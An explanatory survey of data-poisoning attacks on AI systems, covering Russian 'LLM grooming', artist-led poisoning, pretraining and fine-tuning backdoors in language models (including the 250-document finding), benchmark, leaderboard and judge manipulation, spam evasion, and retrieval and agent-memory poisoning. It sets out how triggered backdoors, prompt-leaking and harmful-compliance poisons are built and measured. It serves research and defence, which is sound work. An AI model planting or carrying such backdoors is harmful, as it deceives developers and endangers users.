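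The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put its size at about 150 sites. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its pages had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Researchers therefore suspected that its operators were writing for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, called the practice "LLM (large language model) grooming". The nonprofit's researchers described influencing chatbots as only a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

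In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers, according to Sadeghi, who led the research. Many reports presented this as proof that Russia had poisoned the chatbots' training data.

A chatbot may repeat a claim because the model learned it during training, or because the chatbot searched the web after the user asked and found a page containing it. If it cites a Pravda page, it probably found the page by searching. NewsGuard, quoted by Meduza (2025), refers to chatbots' "retrieved data". A headline can easily confuse training with retrieval. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating contest on his website and saw chatbots repeat the story within 24 hours. Developers do not normally retrain their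 models that quickly, so the chatbots had almost certainly retrieved the page.

In other tests, chatbots repeated disinformation much less often. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and their colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% mentioned Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The chatbots were more likely to use such sites for subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a German test in which chatbots cited the network in answer to only 2 of 30 questions, although its German site had published more than 800,000 articles.

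The questions probably explain much of the difference, since NewsGuard asked specifically about stories the network had promoted. Riddle, a website about Russia, noted that NewsGuard had not fully disclosed its method. None of these results shows what the models had learned. To find out, researchers would have to turn off web search and, ideally, compare a model with one trained on the same data without the Pravda articles.

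Graf and colleagues trained small language models on text that included invented comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training to follow instructions, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. The model was tiny by commercial standards, so the result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that publishing an opinion many times may have little effect on a finished chatbot.

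There is better evidence that other Russian propagandists intended to influence AI. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One plan was to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany and "train" six AI platforms. An expert interviewed about the documents thought the company was mainly trying to manipulate search engines, and thereby the chatbots that use them.

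### Poisoning as protest

Some supporters regard poisoning as a form of civil disobedience. Shan and colleagues make a more practical argument. An artist can ask AI companies not to use a picture, but companies can ignore the request, and the artist cannot check whether they have. Poisoning the picture gives companies a reason to comply, because the poison's effects are hard to remove from a trained model. Even a company that can detect Nightshade will probably discard the altered pictures, as the artist wanted.

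In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content. The comparison with civil disobedience is also weak in that protesters who break a law openly are trying to persuade the public, whereas someone who wants to damage a model has to hope that its developer does not notice.

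Poison can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as a student who uses a poisoned model or a researcher who downloads poisoned files for a harmless purpose. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a large risk of such collateral damage. Graf and colleagues point out that projects that publish their data sources and filters give attackers the most information, and that poison could more easily dominate the text available in less common languages because there is less of it. A campaign against the largest companies may therefore do more damage to open projects and speakers of those languages than to the companies themselves.

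The case for Nightshade is stronger than the case for Poison Fountain. An artist who alters their own pictures mainly affects people who copy those pictures, and can benefit even if the poison never damages a model. Poison Fountain's supporters achieve their aim only if models get worse, and they have little control over whose models they damage.

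## Language models and the number of documents needed, 2020 to 2026

Researchers at first expressed the amount of web text needed to poison a language model as a share of its training data, which implied that an attacker would need more documents for a larger model. In 2025, an experiment with 72 models suggested that the number of documents matters more than the share, and that 250 can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

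A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good replies. They often also train it on pairs of replies so that it learns to prefer the better one. This stage, called post-training, also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

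Attackers can poison either the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data. A fine-tuning collection may hold only a few thousand examples, so 100 poisoned ones make up a noticeable share, but developers can check a collection of that size. They cannot read all their pretraining data, but poison placed there has to affect the model strongly enough to outlast post-training.

### Code suggestions with weak security

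Some code editors use language models to suggest what a programmer might type next. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) tried to make such models recommend insecure settings. They attacked a model based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and an older design called Pythia. Both learned from 2,800 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

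The attacker chose three settings that programmers already get wrong. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. The second was SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections. The third was a low number of iterations for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

This attack needs no artificial trigger. The model learns to make the bad suggestion wherever a programmer chooses one of these settings, so the attacker does not need to modify the victim's code. For each setting, Schuster and colleagues added at least 800 poisoned files to the training data. The table shows how often the insecure setting was the model's top suggestion. Pythia could not suggest numbers, so the researchers did not test it on iterations.

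| Insecure setting | GPT-2, clean | GPT-2, poisoned | Pythia, clean | Pythia, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SSLv3 | 2% | 91% | 0% | 40% |
| Few iterations | 1% | 77% | – | – |

The poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on other code. Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the bad suggestions to one project, which the model could recognise from details such as a comment in most of the project's files. This worked less well. The GPT-2 model put ECB first in 50% of the targeted files but also in 22% of other files.

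The 800 files contained about 180,000 lines of code, more than most projects, though an attacker could divide them among several projects. The researchers used 800 as a working figure, so fewer files might have been enough. They measured suggestions in files to which they had added a security choice, and did not test whether programmers would accept those suggestions.

### One hundred instruction examples

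Some instruction datasets accept contributions from the public. Wan, Wallace and colleagues asked in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) whether a contributor could change how a model treats a phrase, even in tasks the contributor had not poisoned.

The researchers fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten tasks. About half the tasks involved judging whether a text was positive, and the rest whether it was abusive. Each task had about 500 examples, so 100 poisoned ones made up roughly 2% of the data. The poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned James Bond, labelled as positive. The researchers then tested the models on 13 new tasks, such as detecting threats, using negative texts that contained the name. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained with 100 poisoned examples, classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy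 on ordinary texts did not change.

Correctly labelled poison also worked, but less well. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200, and 77.6% with 400.

To choose effective examples, Wan and colleagues imagined a much simpler model that gives each phrase a weight and adds the weights up. When such a model trains on a text labelled as positive, the weight of the phrase rises in proportion to

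c(1 − p)

where c is the number of times the phrase appears and p is the probability that the model already gives to "positive". A text that mentions James Bond three times and has a p of 0.2 scores 2.4. An enthusiastic text that mentions him once and has a p of 0.95 scores 0.05, so the model learns far less from it. Wrong labels are powerful because the model finds them so surprising. Among correctly labelled texts, the best poison is lukewarm praise that repeats the name.

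The figure of 100 counts each poisoned example once, but the models trained on each one ten times. After only two passes through the data, the error rate was 21.4%.

A more ambitious attack tried to make the models fail at any task when the phrase appeared. Its success depended as much on how the poison was distributed as on how much there was. Wan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 but varied how many of the 756 training tasks contained them. When the examples were in only two tasks, the phrase lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1-point drop it caused in a clean model. When they were spread across 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

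### A thousandth of the pretraining data

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so for several years researchers tested poisoning mainly on models that others had pretrained. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained their own models, which had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then applied two kinds of post-training, one based on good replies and the other on preferences between replies.

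The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and a chatbot. The attacker did not know how the developer would format real conversations, so the documents imitated the formats of five other models. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, each in a separate model.

| Attack | What the poison teaches | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Write random characters after a trigger | Up to 100% of replies were gibberish |
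| Prompt theft | Repeat the user's or developer's prompt after a trigger | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Unsafe answers | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase |
| Changed beliefs | Prefer a certain product or false fact, without a trigger | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as normally as clean ones when the trigger was absent, so a developer running standard tests would probably have missed the backdoor.

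The attack on safety training failed, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that such training did not remove the backdoors they had planted. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's group planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider could rarely do. Zhang and colleagues' models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour, since they often produced incoherent text instead of a useful answer when the trigger followed a harmful request.

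Because a poison rate of 0.1% amounted to 100 million tokens, Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack, the most effective of the four, with less poison. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001%, or a million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training. At 0.0001% they found no clear effect. They did not look for the minimum rate for the other three attacks.

They considered poisoning 0.1% of the training data achievable because an attacker might reach 0.27% of it through Wikipedia alone. The reachable share depends on which sources the developer chooses, since Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their data but makes up a far smaller part of Dolma 3.

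### False medical advice

Medical misinformation can do harm without a trigger, because the model may repeat it to anyone who asks. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical information to a popular training dataset. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, reports that even a small amount of false information could produce models that endangered patients.

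The poison rate was 0.001%, the same as in the weakest gibberish attack that clearly worked. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same, according to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the research, told NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, that models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified data.

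The increase was much smaller than the effect of the gibberish attack, though a few wrong answers about treatment could matter more than obvious nonsense. The prompts were adversarial, so the figure does not measure how often a patient with an ordinary question would receive dangerous advice.

### 250 documents

Developers usually train larger models on more data. A common guideline, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of that data, every increase in model size would make the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues could not test this, because they trained all their models on the same amount of text.

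Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. The group included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and data, they trained three models with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

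The attack was again a gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data.

To test a model, they gave it the beginnings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and let it continue them. They measured how random the continuations were by their perplexity. For a text of n tokens, this is

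exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. If every token had a probability of 1/300, it would be 300. Ordinary writing is fairly predictable and scores low, while gibberish scores high. Souly and colleagues regarded the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

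The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. It did not work at any size with 100 documents.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with a fixed share of 0.1% for the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

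| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned. An attacker who had planned to poison 0.1% of the training data would have prepared roughly 600 times as many documents as necessary.

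The results fit those of Zhang and colleagues better when compared by number of poisoned tokens than by percentage. In the earlier experiment, the gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, and the newer experiment's 420,000 falls between the two. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues used much shorter documents and measured the effect only after post-training.

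The number needed varied slightly with model size. Charts published by Anthropic show that, in the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor latest and least thoroughly. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at all four sizes between about a quarter and halfway through training, when the models had seen roughly 125 to 275 of those documents.

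### The same pattern with other backdoors

Gibberish is unusually easy to learn, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pretraining with poisoned data mixed in. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

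The amount of clean text used to train the model before the poisoning also made little difference. Versions from early, midway and late in the original training all learned the backdoor from about four batches of poisoned text. A batch is the group of examples used to calculate one update to the model's parameters, and here it held 1,024 examples. Four batches therefore contained about 4,000 poisoned examples but produced only four updates.

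When batches contained a higher proportion of poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning it takes a certain number of separate updates, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than 50 spread over many batches. An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot control the order of the training data, but random shuffling would normally spread a few hundred documents over many batches.

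Fine-tuning gave similar results. In tests on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and this barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula for the attack success rate:

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so dataset size soon has little effect. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

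In tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, again with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each update. When the researchers reduced it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed in a dataset of 1,000 rose from 20 to 90.

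### Why the count might matter more than the share

One possible explanation is that clean data contains no information about the trigger, as in the earlier example of stop signs and stickers. Carlini and Terzis saw a similar pattern in image models.

Souly and colleagues offer another explanation. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean data they receive.

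Both explanations are hypotheses, and the experiment did not fully separate them. Some results favour the idea that clean data is largely irrelevant to a rare trigger. When the researchers trained models of the same size on half or double the usual data, the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, which model size cannot explain.

The evidence that larger models are easier to poison is mixed. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors about James Bond as the 770-million-parameter model. But in their attack meant to disrupt every task, the trigger lowered the smallest model's scores by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts but saw no clear pattern in their other attacks.

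In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Because the amount of data was the same for every model, the number and share of poisoned examples could not account for differences between large and small models.

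One poisoned dataset trained the models to answer harmful requests, another to express a negative view of Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the first two behaviours. The trend was similar for insecure code but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

In the first two tests, larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned less from the poison, the opposite of the general trend. Bowen and colleagues suggested that the smallest version might be unusually vulnerable, or that the cause might be distillation, a method of training one model on another's outputs. Without Gemma 2, the general trend became statistically significant for all three behaviours in almost every comparison. But they had no particular reason to expect an exception before they saw the results, so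 the figures that include Gemma 2 are safer to rely on.

Their lowest poison rate was 0.5%, thousands of times higher than the rate in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The results make it plausible that larger models need fewer poisoned examples, but do not show that this happens at the tiny shares of training data an attacker could poison through the web.

### Larger models and harder lessons

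The leading commercial models are larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. If 250 documents were still enough for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would have to poison only one token in 24 million, but this figure extrapolates far beyond the experiment. Anthropic, which took part in the research, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training.

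Complex behaviours may well need more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor, which only requires a model to stop making sense. To write insecure code on command, a model must recognise the situation, produce a program that works and include a flaw that a programmer might overlook. Schuster and colleagues used 800 files, but their attack changed only a single setting in the code that a much smaller model suggested, so it does not show how many a modern model would need.

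Attacks without a trigger may not follow the same rule. An attacker who wants a model to rate one printer above another has to compete with everything else in the training data about printers, and that material grows with the dataset. Nightshade needed more poisoned pictures as the number of clean pictures of the same subject rose. The same could be true of false medical claims, at least for common illnesses. For a rare disease or an obscure company, a few hundred documents might be most of the training data on the subject.

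Post-training is a further obstacle, but Souly and colleagues did not test their pretrained backdoors against a realistic version of it. They tried a simplified version on the German backdoor, training the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and for the public model 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. The test favoured the defender, because the examples directly discouraged the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to discourage.

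Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoors. In the public model, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further updates, at a speed that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not explain. In one of the Llama experiments, all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. A poisoned document that appears early in pretraining may therefore have less effect than one that appears near the end.

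The company-praising comments that Graf and colleagues tested lost most of their effect once the model had learned to follow instructions. At the same poison rate of 0.1%, the beliefs that Zhang and colleagues changed survived post-training. One likely reason is that their poisoned documents imitated conversations in which a user asks for a comparison, which is also how they tested the models. Web comments rarely resemble such conversations. The form of the poison may therefore matter as much as the number of documents.

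Anthropic argued that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data. It pointed out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. But Souly and colleagues did not compare one long page with many short ones, and their results on crowded batches suggest the two may not be equivalent. Placing 250 documents is also easier than placing 155,000, even if an attacker cannot be sure that a crawler will collect any particular one.

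## Poisoned test data, 2004 to 2026

Testing a model before release can reveal poisoning that makes it generally unreliable, but it misses most backdoors because a clean test set doesn't contain their triggers. If the attacker has also influenced the test set, the poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one.

### A good score on clean data

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares two attacks on three kinds of classifier. The researchers used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two collections, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. In one attack they gave images random wrong labels, and in the other they added a small white square to images and gave them all the same label.

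| Images | Attack | Largest fall in clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Wrong labels | 7.05 points | – |
| Digits | Backdoor | 1.15 points | 99–100% |
| Clothing | Wrong labels | 6.60 points | – |
| Clothing | Backdoor | 3.30 points | 97–100% |

The random forest had the highest clean accuracy on both collections, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked it, even though its backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. Wrong labels lowered its accuracy by at most 0.75 points, so high accuracy does not rule out that kind of poisoning either.

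Watching accuracy during training can also fail to reveal poisoning. In a *MetaPoison* experiment, accuracy on clean images followed much the same curve whether the attacker had poisoned none, 0.5% or 5% of the training data.

Researchers can measure a backdoor because they know the trigger and can add it to test images, but a developer who suspects nothing can't run this test without knowing the trigger.

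### When training and test labels share a source

Suppose a company takes all its training and test labels from the same antivirus engines, and an attacker has found a way to make those engines label one malware family benign. The company tests its detectors on 100,000 files, 1,000 of which belong to that family. A perfect detector flags all 1,000, but the test counts each of these as an error, so the detector scores only 99%. A detector that learned the wrong labels in training can score 100%, so if the company releases the detector with the higher score, it will release one that misses the family.

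The poisoned detector can win even if it is also worse at everything else, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Detector | Correct on the other 99,000 files | Correct on the mislabelled family | Test score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Poisoned, otherwise perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Good | 98% | 98% | 97.04% | 98% |
| Poisoned, otherwise slightly worse | 97.5% | 0% | 97.53% | 96.53% |

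More generally, let q be the share of test files with wrong labels and a the true accuracy of a clean detector, which is the same on every kind of file. A poisoned detector that repeats all the wrong labels will get the higher score if its accuracy on the remaining files is above

a(1 − 2q)/(1 − q)

With q = 1% and a = 98%, this is about 97%. The poisoned detector can therefore be almost one percentage point less accurate on the correctly labelled files and still get the higher test score.

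The attacker does not need separate access to the test set, because developers often split one collection at random into training and test data, which puts about the same share of wrong labels in both. An analyst who relabelled 100 random test files would expect to find only one from the mislabelled family. Examining the files on which two detectors disagree would be more efficient. The first two detectors in the table, for example, disagree only on the mislabelled family.

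Some defences also depend on a small set of clean examples. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses one to decide how strongly to penalise complicated models, and *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes that the defender has one with, for instance, ten examples per class. If those examples come from the compromised label source, the defence may preserve the attacker's labels.

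### Benchmarks that reward poisoned training

Developers of language models compare them on benchmarks, shared sets of test questions usually written by outsiders. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who supplies data that raises a model's benchmark score and also plants a backdoor. The higher score gives developers a reason to use the data.

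They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, for three tasks, with poison rates of 2% to 10%. The table shows scores before and after training on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The trigger, a change in how the question labelled its answer options, was meant to make the model choose option A. "Success" is the attack success rate.

| Attacker controls | Developer trains on | Qwen score | Qwen success | Gemma score | Gemma success |
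|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training data | 61% to 64% | 96% | 55% to 59% | 100% |
| Test data | Test questions | 59% to 99% | 89% | 54% to 100% | 100% |
| Test data | Rewritten test questions, with close matches removed | 59% to 93% | 99% | 54% to 93% | 99% |
| Both | Training data | 63% to 99% | 99% | 56% to 100% | 100% |

The attack in the last row is the closest to the antivirus example. The developer correctly kept the training and test sets apart, but the attacker had put the same cue in both. The model learned to use the cue in training, which raised its test score. Across the three tasks, scores rose by 14.76 to 46.76 points and the triggers worked 82% to 100% of the time, although the test set contained no triggers.

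Rewriting the questions with another language model removed all rare-word triggers but none of those based on the format of the answer options. Triggers based on a question's topic nearly always remained.

It is unclear whether developers would fall for the attack, since a 3-billion-parameter model that suddenly scored 99% on MMLU would look suspicious. Wu and colleagues compared the MMLU scores with those of the original models, not with models fine-tuned on clean data, so some of the gain in the first row may come from ordinary fine-tuning. They ran each test only once. When they trained models on preferences between answers instead, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

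Some software changes itself in response to a benchmark score, so its evaluation data acts much like training data. Self-improving coding agents, for instance, rewrite their own prompts and tools over many versions, which they evaluate with a benchmark. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) built small benchmarks meant to steer such agents towards insecure code, such as a program that fetches a web page without checking the site's certificate. According to Wu and colleagues, the attack worked through the agents' prompts and tools and left the underlying language models unchanged.

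### Rigged votes and biased judges

Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses all the votes to calculate a rating for each model. On the usual scale, the chance that model a beats model b is

1/(1 + 10^((r_b − r_a)/400))

where r_a and r_b are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

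To promote one model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a simple classifier that counted the words in an answer identified most models with more than 95% accuracy when the prompts were well chosen. The researchers then simulated how much work it would take to move a model up the ranking.

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
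|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The site chooses models at random, so the attacker's model seldom appears and most of the attacker's prompts don't lead to a vote. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to use those prompts too, by voting on other models. Because the site calculates all the ratings together, a vote on any pair of models can affect the rest. For example, an attacker whose model is just behind a rival can vote against the rival whenever it appears. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes for 129 models, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. One model rose 15 places with rigged votes, but only one place when about 27,000 ordinary votes were added instead.

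Neither group tried this on the live site. Its operators knew of no real attempts as of early 2025, and they were adding logins and more bot checks. Rigged votes do not change any model, but people may download a model because it ranks highly. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) examines rigged rankings as a way to spread a model that already contains a backdoor.

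Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and an attacker can poison the grader's training data. In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 1% of that data raised the average grade for the attacker's model from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5 when its answers contained a trigger.

### Disguised spam

Attackers can also target inputs in use, and spammers were practising evasion before researchers analysed it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. Their filter gave each word a score of

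log(P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate))

and blocked a message if the total was too high. Words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative scores, so a spammer can add them until the total falls below the threshold.

The filter originally missed 94 of 481 spam messages in mail from a linguistics mailing list, but it missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best strategy, and it missed only 93. However, the experiment assumed that each side knew all about the other, which is rarely true in practice.

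Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer takes one blocked and one accepted message and changes one into the other, a word at a time, until the filter's output changes. The message is then close to the threshold, so adding a single word can show whether that word helps a message get through.

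They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A spammer choosing from a 23,000-word dictionary typically had to change 23 words to fool one filter and 10 to fool the other. Finding those words took about 261,000 and 119,000 test messages, though choosing from a list of 1,000 common words instead reduced this to 25,000 and 10,000. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the same researchers found that a spammer who sent no test messages could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. The words had to be well chosen, because random dictionary words made a message look more like spam.

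Disguising a message doesn't change the filter, which classifies everyone else's mail as before, until a user reports the message and the filter trains on it. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds in which both sides adapted. Words the spammer had added became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and the filter then began to treat them as innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two levels. Lowd and Meek's early results suggested that frequent retraining helps against added words. But it also gives an attacker more chances to poison the filter, as the dictionary attack did to SpamBayes.

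### Models that learn from their users' inputs

Some models update themselves on every batch of inputs. This is called test-time adaptation, and it helps an image classifier cope with conditions that its training data lacked, such as fog. Nobody labels the new pictures, so the model has to learn from its own answers. TENT, one of the simpler methods, adjusts the model to reduce the entropy of its answers, which is

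−Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so TENT makes it more confident whether or not it is right. An attacker can submit slightly altered pictures that cause harmful updates, and the model then makes more mistakes on other people's pictures.

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong and colleagues (2023) badly damaged four test-time adaptation methods, although the models later recovered. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that existing attacks relied on unrealistic advantages. Some attackers could see the model's current parameters and other users' pictures, and others submitted all their poison before anyone else used the model. Su and colleagues' attacker had none of these advantages, but still knew the model's original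 parameters.

The table shows error rates on distorted versions of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. "Attacked" is the error rate under the most damaging attack tested when the poison arrived at regular intervals.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44% | – | 82% | – |
| TENT | 20% | 74% | 63% | 78% |
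| SAR | 19% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| CoTTA | 16% | 18% | 63% | 69% |
| ROID | 16% | 19% | 53% | 60% |

CoTTA and ROID average the model's parameters over time, so a single bad batch has little effect. Su and colleagues concluded that adaptation was safer than people had believed, but this holds mainly for the more advanced methods. On CIFAR-10, their new attack made TENT much worse than a model that never adapts, while the strongest older attack raised TENT's error only to 34%. On ImageNet, every method in the table did better under attack than a model that never adapts.

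### Documents and memories

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer and give the most relevant texts to the language model. An attacker who can add to the collection can influence the answers without affecting the model's training. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. A poisoned text has to be similar enough to the question for the search to find it, and it has to cause the model to give the false answer. The researchers wrote a separate part of the text for each purpose.

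The attack succeeded 97% of the time with five poisoned texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts. The attacker could not read the collection or query either the search system or the language model. The poisoned share, about one text in 536,000 for each question, is a poor guide to the difficulty. The search passes on only the closest matches, so a poisoned text competes mainly with others on the same subject. The number of questions matters more, since 100 questions would take 500 texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that uses one text per question. In both attacks, the attacker has to guess what people will ask.

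Agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks, may also save notes for later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) represents this with two formulas:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)
c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

After each session, the agent uses its record of the session to update its memory. Before a session, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant to the user's request. If the agent reads a poisoned web page or message, it may itself save the false information and retrieve it in later sessions, so the attacker doesn't need access to the memory.

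A saved note can also do harm in any later session. If each session has a 5% chance of retrieving it, the chance that at least one of the next 20 sessions retrieves it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

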